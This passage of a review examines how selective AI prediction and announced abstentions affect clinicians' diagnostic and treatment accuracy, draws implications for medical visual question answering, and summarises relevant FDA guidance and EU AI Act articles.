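A message would remove this ambiguity, but it might also influence the diagnosis. Retrospective simulations usually assume that clinicians who see such a message will decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

The same group's 2023 trial had already shown why a hospital might want to hide wrong predictions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Explanations shown with the predictions gave little protection, since accuracy still fell by about nine points.

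In the 2025 study, each clinician assessed nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, using notes, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) were each contributing to the respiratory failure, and chose treatments. They assessed the first three patients without AI and the other six with a classifier's score from 0 to 100 for each condition.

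The researchers selected 28 of the classifier's 135 predictions, on which its average accuracy was 10%. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw these predictions in the same way as the rest. The other 134 clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. They first had to confirm that they understood this to mean the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition. The table covers only those 28 predictions.

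| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Abstention announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False diagnoses, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, when it was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

An appendix gives slightly different figures for diagnostic accuracy (63%, 53% and 62%), but the pattern is the same. Hiding the wrong predictions prevented most of the loss of diagnostic accuracy, mainly by reducing false diagnoses. It did not bring missed diagnoses or missed treatments back down to the level without AI.

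Tang and Chen cite this study as showing that clinicians who know a model abstained miss more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. The study supports this for treatments, where the increase from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not significant. Tang and Chen also write that deferral relocates errors instead of removing them. This fits the comparison with no AI better than the comparison with wrong predictions, where announcing an abstention instead of showing the prediction raised diagnostic accuracy by eight points.

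Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions after an abstention, and the condition is present in half of them. At these rates, they would miss 35 more diagnoses than without AI but make 30 fewer false ones. Both kinds of treatment error would increase, with 55 more missed treatments and about five more unneeded ones.

Jabbour and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Despite the check, clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent. The predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), and this perceived difficulty may have led them to second-guess a correct first impression.

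Experience with AI may help clinicians handle abstentions. Among clinicians who had used AI in their practice, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37% after an abstention, while among those who had not, they rose from 30% to 43%. The study was too small to test this difference, but the difference is a good reason to include training in a future trial.

The design leaves some doubt about the cause. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could have contributed to the later errors. No group had predictions hidden without a message, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of seeing only some of the predictions.

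The abstentions were also much better targeted than they would be with a confidence score, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to rely on a score that hides some correct predictions and shows some wrong ones, so its clinicians would probably benefit less.

### Explaining why the model abstained

The message "The model defers to you" gives the clinician no reason for the abstention. Yang and Wu (2026) point out in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* that a model may abstain because it needs more information or because the case needs a clinician.

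Yang and Wu tested three text models on 50 synthetic patients. Each patient appeared in four versions, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available information. The models could diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions on 137 of the 200 versions.

The models' reasons for abstaining were not always sound. Even when all the information had been revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%. If a hospital displayed Qwen's requests, clinicians would look for information that didn't exist. No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show whether giving a reason would prevent the missed treatments that followed abstentions given without one.

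Some clinicians may soon work with AI that expresses doubt about its own output. Medical Economics (2026) reports that researchers at MIT Critical Data, a consortium that develops medical AI, are introducing a framework for such AI to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health. The researchers say the framework could also apply to X-rays.

### What carries over to medical VQA

The studies differ in both the AI system and what the clinicians saw:

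| Study | AI system | What the clinicians saw |
|---|---|---|
| Jungmann and colleagues | Image classifier | Heatmap, answer and certainty |
| Prinster and colleagues | Simulated advice | Advice, confidence level and explanation |
| Residents with risk estimates | Language model | Estimated risk |
| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues | Lesion-marking software | Marked regions |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Classifier using X-rays and records | Scores and abstention messages |
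| Yang and Wu | Text models | No clinicians took part |

Clinicians probably tend to follow wrong advice from VQA models too, because they did so with several other kinds of system. The size of the effect may differ, since a VQA model can support a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, which might be more persuasive than a mark or a number.

Abstentions could cause less trouble in VQA than in Jabbour and colleagues' study, where clinicians saw some predictions about a patient while others were missing, and the visible ones may have distracted them. A radiologist who asks a VQA system one question gets either an answer or an abstention. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 study that used this simpler arrangement. People looked for animals in wildlife photographs, and deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. Diagnosis is a very different task, but the result suggests that abstention is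 worth testing separately in VQA.

Such a trial should give clinicians the same cases under five conditions: no AI, an answer without a score, an answer with a score, an answer hidden without notice, and an announced abstention. It should report missed findings and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy did not show the difference between them in Jabbour's study. It would need about 780 readings of positive cases in each group to reliably detect a rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46%, and more if each clinician reads several cases.

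### What the rules ask for

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a VQA system sold for diagnosis would normally count as a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026.

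The FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers tell the agency how they developed and tested a model, and tell users about its performance and limitations. FDA guidance is not binding, so neither document can require a calibrated score for each answer. In 2026, the agency asked for comments on generative AI devices through a discussion paper, which also imposes no requirements.

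The European Union's AI Act is binding and treats most AI-based diagnostic devices as high-risk. Three of its articles bear on confidence:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for a hospital to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.
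- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the manufacturer must declare the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use.

The Act as passed in 2024 would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

Tang and Chen write that regulators and professional bodies expect a description of calibrated uncertainty for each case. They cite the AI Act among their sources, but none of the Act's three relevant articles contains this expectation. A confidence score could help a manufacturer meet the transparency and oversight duties, but the accuracy declaration covers the whole system rather than each answer.
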